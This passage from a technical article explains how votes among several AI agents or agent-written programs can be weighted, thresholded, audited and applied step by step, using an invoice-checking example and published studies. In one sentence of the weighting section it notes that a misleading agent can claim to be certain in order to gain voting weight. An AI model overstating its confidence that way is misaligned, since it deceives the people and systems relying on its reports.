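When the vote is right, the dissenters are exactly the agents that erred, so subtracting the share of dissenters from the share of agents that erred gives zero. When the vote is wrong, the dissenters are the agents that were right, so the two shares add up to one.

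Chen's two groups of three agents from the previous section both have an average error of 50% and an average disagreement of 25%. In group 1, all the disagreement falls on tasks that the vote gets wrong, so the vote is wrong on 50% + 25% = 75% of tasks. In group 2, all the disagreement falls on tasks that the vote gets right, so the vote is wrong on only 50% − 25% = 25% of tasks.

A single number for a group's diversity says little about the accuracy of its vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten such numbers and doubted that they are much use for building ensembles. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* later disputed this after extensive experiments. Part of the difficulty is that diversity and individual accuracy usually change together. When Wood and colleagues changed only the number of decision trees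 in an ensemble, their measure of diversity explained over 99% of the variation in how much the ensemble gained. When they changed the depth of the trees, which also changes each tree's accuracy, the figure fell to about 59%. Diversity is most useful for choosing among agents of similar accuracy.

### Bagging, boosting and stacking

Three standard methods of ensemble learning have rough equivalents for agents.

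| Method | With classifiers | With agents | Graded tasks needed for agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Train each classifier on a random resample of the data, then vote or average | Run one model several times with some randomness in its choice of words | No |
| Boosting | Train classifiers one after another, each concentrating on earlier errors | Add an agent with instructions for the tasks that earlier agents got wrong | Yes |
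| Stacking | Train a second model to combine the classifiers' outputs | Learn from past tasks which answer each pattern of votes points to | Yes |

Bagging reduces errors that come from the random choice of training data, but not errors that all the models share. Wood and colleagues show this for 30 decision trees predicting house prices in California. The ensemble's squared error was 0.30, and about 0.28 of that was shared error that adding more trees would not remove.

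When the votes come from repeated runs of one language model, the result converges on the model's most frequent answer as more runs are added. The vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of tasks on which that answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič used this to predict the accuracy of their teams, and their predictions were off by 0.48 percentage points on average.

They also give an upper limit on what copies can gain, which a company can calculate before paying for them. Let *p*ₖ be the model's chance of being right on task *k*, and suppose each task has two possible answers. Very many copies will almost certainly be right if *p*ₖ is above one half and wrong if it is below. Voting thus changes the chance of success by the smaller of *p*ₖ and 1 − *p*ₖ, which is never more than 2*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ). Averaging over all tasks gives

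gain from voting ≤ 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*),

where *p* is the model's average accuracy and *r* is the error correlation between copies. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.8, the gain cannot exceed 6.4 percentage points. The gains in their experiments were on average only 11% to 21% of the limit.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that making one model's word choice more random did not make a vote among its copies more accurate. It became more common for at least one copy to find the right answer, but the added randomness also spread votes over wrong answers.

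Using different models can cancel some of the error that copies of one model share, particularly when the aggregator averages numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models answer Fermi questions and measured how many powers of ten each estimate was off by. Errors that recurred in every run made up about 87% of a model's squared error, so averaging copies helped little. Averaging one estimate from each of five small models by different developers gave an error of 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone and at least 1.68 for the average of 30 runs of any one of them. On mathematics and knowledge questions, where the aggregator has to count votes, the five models' combined answer was right 39.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the best of the five alone.

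In boosting, each new classifier concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones, so someone must first know which answers were wrong. A company with 300 graded invoices could collect the ones its agents misjudged, notice that most involve split deliveries, and write instructions for an agent to handle those. That agent may be worse on ordinary invoices, so it should either vote only on split deliveries or have its vote weighted by how reliable it is on each type of invoice.

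Stacking also needs graded tasks, because the second model has to learn which answer tends to be right for each combination of the agents' answers, and the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) combined models with a lookup table that gives, for every pattern of true-or-false votes, the answer that was right more often in past data. On 10,000 statements made from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, their best group of six models had an error rate of 14.1%. With all 13 models the error rate rose to about 17.1%, although GPT-4.1 alone erred on only about 15%. Thirteen votes can form 8,192 patterns, and the table was built from 8,000 statements, so many patterns appeared rarely or never in its data.

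### Copies of the best model or a mix

A company with one clearly superior model might run five copies of it, or one copy each of five different models. The five copies would be more accurate on average, because the mix includes weaker models, but copies tend to repeat one another's errors more than different models do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for combining different models in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. In their method, several models answer a question, and further models read those answers and write improved ones. Using only open models, the method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4-based judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer.

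*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) then replaced the mix of models with repeated answers from one model, a variant called Self-MoA. Six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of six models, scored 65.7% when another model combined them. One answer from each of the six models scored 59.1% in the same set-up. Alone, WizardLM scored 53.1% and the weakest model 25.4%, so using weaker models for variety greatly lowered the quality of the answers being combined.

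The pattern held on questions with fixed answers. Li and colleagues took three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics, and tried 13 ways of mixing six answers from them. On each subject, six answers from the specialist beat every mixture, by 0.1 points in general knowledge, 3.75 in code and 0.8 in mathematics. Across more than 70 combinations of models and settings, both quality and diversity were associated with better results, but a typical difference in quality mattered more than a typical difference in diversity on all three test sets.

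Mixing did help in some cases. When the questions came from all three subjects and the system could not identify the subject of each one, the best mixture scored 60.0%, slightly more than the 59.7% scored by copies of the best all-round model. Sending each question to the right specialist would have given 62.7%. In another test, Li and colleagues started with 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of similar accuracy raised the result by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

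These systems had a model write the final answer, so the results do not transfer directly to votes. Having equally strong members seems at least as important in a vote, because a model writing the final answer can ignore a bad answer, whereas a plain vote counts every answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half of their questions to find the best group of five among eight models, then tested that group on the other half. The group was right 83.2% of the time, 22 percentage points above its average member but below its strongest member, which reached 86.8%.

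### Choosing agents for what they add

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best group of *k* models for true-or-false questions would be the *k* most accurate ones. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better choice because it corrects errors that the others share.

One method starts with the most accurate model and keeps adding the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. That amount is higher if the model is accurate, lower if it repeats the answers of the models already chosen, and higher if those models' errors help to predict its own. A lookup table can learn such a pattern of errors and correct for it, but a simple count of votes cannot, so the method suits aggregators that learn from graded data.

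Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false statements from medical exams. The five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had an error rate of 17.0% as a group. Choosing five models based on information lowered the error rate to 16.3%, with a group made up of GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1 and one model each from three other developers. A rule that only balanced accuracy against repetition included two models that were about 66% accurate among its first three choices, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. These differences are small, and GPT-5-chat alone erred on about 17% of the statements, so the larger groups offered a modest benefit at best.

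Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how far the error rate can fall as the group grows. They assume, as Chen does, that each model has a hidden score on each task with a component common to all models. With unlimited equally good models, the vote fails whenever this common component alone is bad enough to make most of them fail. The error rate then cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where ε is the error rate of each model, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For models that err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.55, the average in the medical test, the floor is 12.8%. Beyond a few members, finding a model with a lower correlation does more good than adding another of the same kind.

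Choosing agents by information requires graded tasks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid this requirement by comparing how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. A compression program can store two texts in little more space than one if they share phrasing and structure. Tieman and Markou then removed the similarity due to length and the choice of characters, which they estimated by shuffling each text. The result measures how differently two models organise their answers.

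Models that wrote more differently by this measure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks (partial correlation −0.22, controlling for differences in meaning and accuracy). Tieman and Markou also compared the 200 most diverse of 501,942 five-model groups with groups of similar accuracy. A group counted as answering only if at least three of its models gave the same answer. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, versus 12.7 for the comparison groups, and 72.4 right answers, versus 71.6.

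The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones. They left 5.5 more questions unanswered because their members agreed less often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Choosing diverse members did not make the vote more accurate than the best model. Even with a plurality vote, which answers more questions, the diverse groups got 78.1% of questions right, while their best member got 84.7%. The sensible way to use both selection methods is to shortlist agents of similar accuracy and then pick those that fail on different tasks.

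### Giving better agents more weight

Suppose one invoice agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with independent errors. A simple majority is right in these cases:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%.
- The best agent and one other are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%.
- Only the two weaker agents are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%.

The total is 79.2%, so the company would do better to use the 90% agent alone. Weighted votes fix this. Assume that "pay" and "hold" are equally likely before anyone votes. If an agent with accuracy *p* votes "hold", that vote is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely when "hold" is right as when "pay" is right. For independent agents these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule is to give each agent the weight

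*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and choose the option with the larger total.

The 90% agent gets a weight of 2.20 and the two 60% agents get 0.41 each. Their combined weight is 0.81, so they cannot outvote the best agent, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. Six 60% agents could outvote it if they all agreed. Two agents that agree can outvote it if each is right more than 75% of the time. If both are right 80% of the time, the weighted vote gives the same results as a simple majority and is right 92.8% of the time. An agent at 50% gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight because its vote is evidence for the other option.

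The weight becomes ln((*m* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)) when there are *m* possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. An agent that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions should therefore still get a positive weight of 0.69.

The starting odds matter too. If 95% of invoices are correct, "pay" starts with a lead of ln 19, or 2.94. A three-to-two vote for "hold" among agents that are each right 90% of the time adds only 2.20 to the other side, so the invoice is still more likely to be correct. The company may still hold it, because paying a wrong invoice can cost more than delaying a correct one.

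The weights are only as reliable as the measured accuracies used to calculate them. An agent with no errors on 300 test invoices would get an infinite weight and decide every vote. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each agent's record would limit that agent's weight to 5.7.

Correlation between agents causes a more serious error. Suppose an agent that is right 90% of the time votes with two copies of a model that is right 80% of the time, and the copies always give the same answer. Each copy has a weight of 1.39, so together they outvote the better agent whenever they disagree with it, and accuracy falls to 80%. The two copies should share one weight because they provide only as much information as one. Weighting votes by the agents' stated confidence adds another problem, because a misleading agent can claim to be certain.

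### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the accuracy of several observers when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to agents, it begins by treating the majority answer to each task as correct. It then calculates how often each agent gives one answer when another is supposedly correct, and uses these rates to weight the votes and calculate new probabilities for the right answers. It keeps recalculating the rates and probabilities until they stop changing.

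This can work because agreement between agents contains information about their accuracy. Take three agents choosing between two options, and for each pair let *c* be twice their rate of agreement minus one. If their errors are independent, and each agent is equally accurate on both options, the accuracy *p*₁ of the first agent satisfies

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃.

The 90% agent would agree with each 60% agent 58% of the time, and the two 60% agents would agree with each other 52% of the time. The values of *c* are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.64 and *p*₁ = 90%. The calculation finds the best agent without any graded invoices. It has to assume that the agents are mostly better than chance, because three agents that were wrong as often as these are right would agree just as often.

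If the two weaker agents use the same model and agree with each other 95% of the time, and nothing else changes, *c*₂₃ is 0.90. The formula then estimates the best agent's accuracy at 58% and that of each weak agent at 97%, so the weighted vote would follow the weak pair and ignore the agent that is right 90% of the time. The method assumes that the agents' errors are unrelated once the right answer is fixed, and agents that share a model or a document violate this assumption. Wood and colleagues note that the assumption is sometimes called the Dawid-Skene model.

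Any rating based on agreement with the group can reward agents for sharing a common error. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rates agents by how often they have agreed with the winning answer, and uses the ratings to decide which agents to call first. Using the same ratings as voting weights would give more influence to agents that share an error. It is better to base weights on the agents' results on a few hundred graded tasks. Without such tasks, the company should keep only one agent per model before applying Dawid and Skene's method.

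### Requiring more than a majority

An aggregator can also abstain, for example by sending an invoice to a person unless at least four of the five agents agree. The table compares two groups of five agents. In the first, each agent is right 90% of the time and errors are independent. In the second, which handles the split deliveries from the previous section, each agent has an 80% chance of error on one invoice in ten and a 2% chance on the rest.

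| Votes required | Independent errors: right / wrong / sent to a person | Split deliveries: right / wrong / sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% / 0.9% / 0% | 90.6% / 9.4% / 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% / 0.05% / 8.1% | 89.7% / 7.4% / 2.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% / 0.001% / 41.0% | 81.4% / 3.3% / 15.4% |

Requiring a fourth vote removes about 95% of the wrong decisions if the agents' errors are independent, but only about 20% if the errors are shared, because four or five agents usually make the same mistake on a split delivery. The agents unanimously make the wrong decision on 3.3% of all invoices.

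In tests with real models, stricter voting rules reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. Among the diverse groups that Tieman and Markou selected, requiring four matching answers instead of three reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 5.0 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell from 72.4 to 50.7. Requiring all five to match left 1.4 wrong answers and 28.0 right ones. The diverse groups also lost their advantage over other groups under the four-vote rule. They gave somewhat fewer wrong answers, but only because they answered fewer questions.

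The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a person's review costs €5 and a wrong payment costs €200, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong payment exceeds 2.5%. The company can estimate that chance from its graded invoices by counting how often decisions with five, four or three matching votes were wrong. Because a payment is harder to reverse than a delay, the company can also require four agents to agree before paying an invoice but hold it if only two object.

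### Grouping free-form answers before counting

To apply any of these rules, the aggregator must identify which answers are the same. It can match numbers directly if they are in a fixed format, but it must compare written answers by meaning. One common approach is to have a model judge whether each pair of answers means the same thing. Another is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are close.

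How strictly the aggregator compares answers can change which one wins. A strict comparison splits the votes for one answer among its different wordings, while a loose one may merge "the supplier delivered 38 chairs" with "the supplier delivered 40 chairs", since the sentences differ in only one number. Groups can also grow by chaining. If the aggregator treats amounts within €5 of each other as equal, €4,180 matches €4,185 and €4,185 matches €4,190, but €4,180 doesn't match €4,190. Comparing every answer with a fixed representative of each group prevents this chaining. People should check the grouping on a sample of past answers, just as they check the agents.

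It often helps to ask for the parts of an answer and vote on those. Suppose three agents work out what the company owes for the chairs:

| Agent | Quantity | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | €110 | €4,180 |
| B | 40 | €110 | €4,400 |
| C | 38 | €100 | €3,800 |

A vote on the total amounts ends in a three-way tie. Separate votes on quantity and price give 38 and €110, which a program can multiply to get €4,180. This works when the parts are independent. If one part depends on another, separate votes can produce a nonsensical combination that no agent proposed.

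When the answers are long reports, a model can read them all and write a new one instead of counting votes. That model needs to be good at the task itself. In one test by Li and colleagues, a mathematics model solved 69.6% of problems alone. The score fell to 68.4% when a general model combined six of its answers, and was 69.8% when the mathematics model combined them.

### Examining the reasoning or checking the answer

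A vote count doesn't reflect why the agents disagree. If four agents overlooked the delivery record and the fifth quotes the line that shows 38 chairs, the fifth has better evidence but is outvoted. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system built for such cases. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and uses embeddings to merge similar steps into a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branch, a separate model is given the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each side, and it picks the side with better support.

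Yang and colleagues tested it with four ways of organising groups of agents and four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. On average it was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. They also looked separately at questions on which the majority was right and questions on which only a minority was:

| Method, on GSM8K | Right when the majority is right | Right when only a minority is right |
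|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model judging the complete answers | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| A model solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor overturns the majority in 2.7% of the cases where the majority is right, and it picks the correct answer in 65.4% of the cases where only a minority of agents gave it. At these rates, it is more accurate than majority voting if the minority is right more than once for every 24 times the majority is right. A model that judges the complete answers would match majority voting only if minorities were right more often than majorities, so adding such a judge can easily make the result worse.

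The gain also depends on how good the agents already are. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model. Yang and colleagues trained the auditing model on graded examples to keep it from simply favouring the more popular side, so this method also needs known answers to work at its best. The method cannot help if every agent makes the same mistake.

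When a program can check an answer, checking is usually better than counting votes or judging answers. With a perfect check, the system needs only one right answer instead of a majority. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, at least one is right 99.0% of the time, while the majority is right only 68.3% of the time. With an imperfect check that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the system is right 96.0% of the time if it uses the first answer that passes.

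Such a check becomes less trustworthy as the tasks get harder. If each agent is right only 10% of the time, 31% of the answers that pass the same check are wrong, because it receives many more wrong answers. The aggregator can then hold a vote among the answers that passed instead of taking the first. For an invoice, a program can compare the quantity billed with the delivery record and recalculate the total. The agents are left to decide questions that no simple program can settle, such as whether a late credit note covers the missing chairs.

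## Voting on programs written by several coding agents

When a task has clear rules, agents can write a program for it instead of handling every case themselves. The company could give several coding agents the same specification for checking invoices, run all their programs on every invoice, and use a vote on the outputs to decide whether to pay. This is called N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in 1978 for human programmers.

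The agents write the programs once, and after that each extra invoice costs almost nothing to check. The company can therefore use many more voters than if agents read every invoice, and it can test the programs on a million invented invoices before using them. But a program that mishandles split deliveries will do so every time until someone repairs it, whereas an agent that overlooks a missing delivery today may notice one tomorrow.

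*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to have a language model write the versions. It used GPT-4o to rewrite 30 functions from open-source C projects and kept the 170 of 600 rewrites that a formal checker could prove equivalent to the original. The rewrites run together, and the program stops if any of them disagree. This protects against bugs in the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, but not against a mistake in the original function, because every equivalent copy contains it.

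### Twenty-seven programs by students

Voting protects against programmers' mistakes only if separately written programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program in Pascal without discussing it. The program reads up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor.

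Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program. A single wrong value counted as a failure.

If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on an input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

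If *P*₀ is the chance that no version fails on an input and *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one does, two or more should fail on 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁ of the inputs. If the students' programs failed independently, this would be about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

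Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the failures to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program had to compare numbers to only six significant digits. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might still be useful but may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts.

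### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of the remaining 21, twelve did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong outputs.

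| Results on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Expected inputs with two or more failures, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Actual inputs with two or more failures | 1,255 | 429 |

Most of the shared failures came from computing the wrong circle. Three of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, the minimum enclosing circle. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. This mistake affected two of the three conditions.

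The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit in a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0), but the circle that passes through all three, their circumcircle, has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they do not.

Changing the tool or the programming language did not prevent this mistake. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

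Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too harsh here, since the condition that the points can be "contained within or on a circle" is difficult to program but not ambiguous. Their other example supports the claim better. The specification lets programmers measure an angle in either direction, but near the threshold the two measurements can give different results when the program compares only six digits. The students' mistake with cosines had the same cause.

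Both experiments used the same unusual program. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains that some programs mask errors, which makes versions fail together. When an output is true if any one of several conditions holds, an error in one condition has no effect unless all the others are false. Inputs that make the others false expose errors in every version at once, even unrelated errors. The interceptor program has many such steps, so Bishop considered it a possible worst case. Masking does not fully explain the circle failures, however, because those versions contain the same mistake.

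### How much the vote gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and counted a vote as wrong if at least two members failed. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the improvement, however, comes from outvoting one bad program. The worst version failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 put together. The published counts allow the same calculation without it:

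| | All 48 versions | Without the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one version | 387 | 173 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | 131 | 123 |
| Reduction | 66% | 29% |
| Expected inputs with two or more failures | 115 | 31 |
| Actual inputs with two or more failures | 429 | 429 |

The bad version also makes the failures look more independent than they are, because it fails so often that more shared failures would be expected by chance.

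Voting among three versions removes few of the remaining failures because 18 versions, including the worst, fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of these 18 gets all 419 wrong. This happens in 31.3% of groups, so the average number of failures after voting is 131 (31.3% of 419).

Longer testing would have achieved much of what the vote did. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 13% chance of passing 200 tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. The circle mistake is harder to find this way, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a two in three chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

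About 68% of groups of three programs were flawless, compared with 56% of single programs. But 10,296 of the 11,844 flawless groups had at least two programs that never failed. Only the other 1,548 were flawless because their faulty programs failed on different inputs.

A much larger vote, among all 48 versions, would have been right on every input because 27 of them never failed. This agrees with the Eckhardt-Lee model, in which adding voters eventually helps if no input causes half of the population of programs to fail. Running 48 small programs on each invoice is affordable, but running 48 agents usually costs too much.

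### Which differences between versions help

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then counted a program or a vote as correct only if it passed all the remaining tests. Single programs were correct 88% of the time on average, votes among three programs 90%, and votes among five 91%.

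They also calculated each vote's gain over single programs as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. For example, if single programs are correct 88% of the time, a vote is correct 91% of the time, and a vote with independent failures would be correct 95% of the time, the vote has gained three of seven possible percentage points, or 0.43. The actual fraction was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five.

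| Versions in the group | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Varying the model helps most. Each of the twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than from adding more of its own programs. The most complementary pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain in groups of five. Changing the prompt style made little difference.

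A group that gains more from voting is not necessarily more reliable. Groups of five programs from one model were correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, because the stronger models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests. GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, while the best pair of models, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. The company should therefore compare any group of programs with the best single program in it, as it would compare a group of agents with the best single agent.

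Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of examining the layout. Different failure patterns can still help a vote, since the majority is correct on at least some inputs, but they are weak evidence that the agents understood the problem differently.

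These were mostly small or older models, and the problems were short and precisely specified. Newer agents that test their own code will probably make fewer simple mistakes, but the interceptor experiment shows that such agents can still share a misconception.

The evidence on languages is mixed. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, had 14 models write programs for three contest problems. On one problem, at a particular level of reliability, pairing a C++ program with a Java program reduced failures about 44,000-fold, compared with about 4,800-fold for random pairs from all the models' programs. But they counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. A real system gets that benefit only if it can tell which program is right or can stop safely when the two disagree. Almeida and colleagues also warn that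 ratios at such high reliability can depend on very few kinds of fault. Adding a second language takes little effort to try, but it won't correct a misunderstanding of the task, as the circle mistake showed.

In most of the comparisons, pairing a human-written program with a model-written one worked better than pairing two from the same source. If the company already has a human-written invoice-checking program, it has good reason to keep that program as a voter.

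### Clarifying the specification before voting

All the agents work from the same specification, so a gap in it can mislead every one of them. Bishop found that specifications were the main cause of common faults in early experiments, partly because testing removes other faults more easily. In one experiment with reactor software, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

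On one problem in a recent study by Almeida and colleagues, commercial models' programs often failed on 98 of the 99 test inputs, while human programmers did well on most of them. They suspect that the models' programs did not meet requirements such as the exact output format. If so, a vote among these programs would mostly have confirmed the same wrong output.

The company should therefore decide how to treat such things as split deliveries, late credit notes and rounding before any agent starts writing. It can also use the programs to find questions it has missed. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which a player may erase a number from a list if the number is not divisible by its position plus one. The task is to decide whether the player can erase the whole list.

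For the list 1, 3, the player can first erase the 1. If the 3 moves up to position 1, the player can erase it too, because 3 is not divisible by 2. If the 3 stays at position 2, the player cannot erase it, because 3 is divisible by 3. The rules do not specify whether numbers move up, so two programs can both follow them and give different answers.

BeSpec has a model split the specification into numbered clauses and predict how a correct program should behave under each. It then generates several programs, runs them on the same inputs and looks for behaviour that does not match the predictions. When it finds a mismatch, it uses the examples supplied with the task, where possible, to decide which behaviour is correct. Otherwise it relies on agreement among programs that reproduce all the examples, and then on a separate model that is given only the original task and the competing behaviours.

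If the cause is an unclear clause, BeSpec rewrites it and generates new programs. If the clause was clear and a program contains a bug, BeSpec leaves the specification unchanged. With three models, this method raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 9% to 24% relative to the strongest rival method. Agreement among the programs can still be misleading if they all rest on the same wrong assumption.

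### Treating disagreement as a bug report

When a vote hides a program's wrong output, people may not notice that the program needs repair. Before using its programs, the company should run them on many invented invoices and have someone investigate every disagreement. It doesn't need to know the correct outputs to do this. In the interceptor experiment, comparing one of the 18 versions that shared the circle mistake with a flawless one would have shown 419 disagreements in a million inputs. Once someone understood the cause, they could have corrected all 18 versions.

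When programs disagree, the investigation should include the ones that won the vote, because a majority that shares a fault can outvote the correct program. In one experiment that Bishop describes, researchers examined all three programs after every discrepancy and found 31 of 33 faults. In another, which counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, comparing the programs revealed 18 of 27 faults. The difference in procedure may explain part of the gap.

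Some disagreements are harmless, as when two programs round an amount differently, so the company needs to decide how large a difference matters. Bishop also describes railway signals where either of two trains could safely wait. Each program may make a valid choice, but voting on each signal separately could mix the two plans, so the system must adopt one consistent set of signals.

Once the programs are in use, the company can hold any invoice on which they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement in the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. Based on the counts from the interceptor experiment, two randomly chosen agent-written programs would both be wrong on an average of 57 inputs in a million, while a vote among three would give 131 wrong results in a million. The pair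 would also stop on about 660 other inputs in a million where only one program was wrong. At that rate, the company would send about one invoice in 1,500 to a person.

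## Voting at every step of a long task

Many agents work through a long series of steps, each building on the one before. Suppose an agent has to calculate how much the company owes a supplier after 100 invoices, credit notes and payments. The agent updates a running balance with every entry, so a single mistake normally makes the final balance wrong.

If each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *s* steps are right with probability *p*^*s*. At 99% per step, an agent completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps without error, it would need an error rate of about one in ten million steps.

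### One vote at the end or one at every step

The company could have five agents each process all 100 entries and then vote on the final balance. Each agent is right 37% of the time. If the agents that err all reach the same wrong balance, the vote is right 26% of the time. If they each reach a different wrong balance, two correct agents are enough to win, and the vote is right about 60% of the time.

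Alternatively, the five agents could vote after every entry and all start the next one from the winning balance. The vote is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, so the final balance is right 99.9% of the time. Both plans use 500 agent steps, but voting at every step removes an error before later steps build on it. With 1,000 entries, voting at every step still gives the right balance 99% of the time. With a single vote at the end, the chance that even one of the five agents has the right balance is 0.02%.

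### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea to its extreme. Its method, MAKER, splits a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each agent only one. The agent receives the general procedure, the current state and the previous action. It returns the next action and the resulting state, which the program passes to the next agent.

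For each step, MAKER collects answers until one of them has *k* more votes than any other. If *k* is 3, three matching answers settle the step. If one of the first three differs, the leading answer needs four votes to one. Easy steps therefore need few votes, and disputed ones automatically get more.

MAKER also discards answers that are too long or not in the requested format, and generates new ones. Many systems try to repair badly formatted answers, but Meyerson and colleagues found that such answers often came from confused reasoning.

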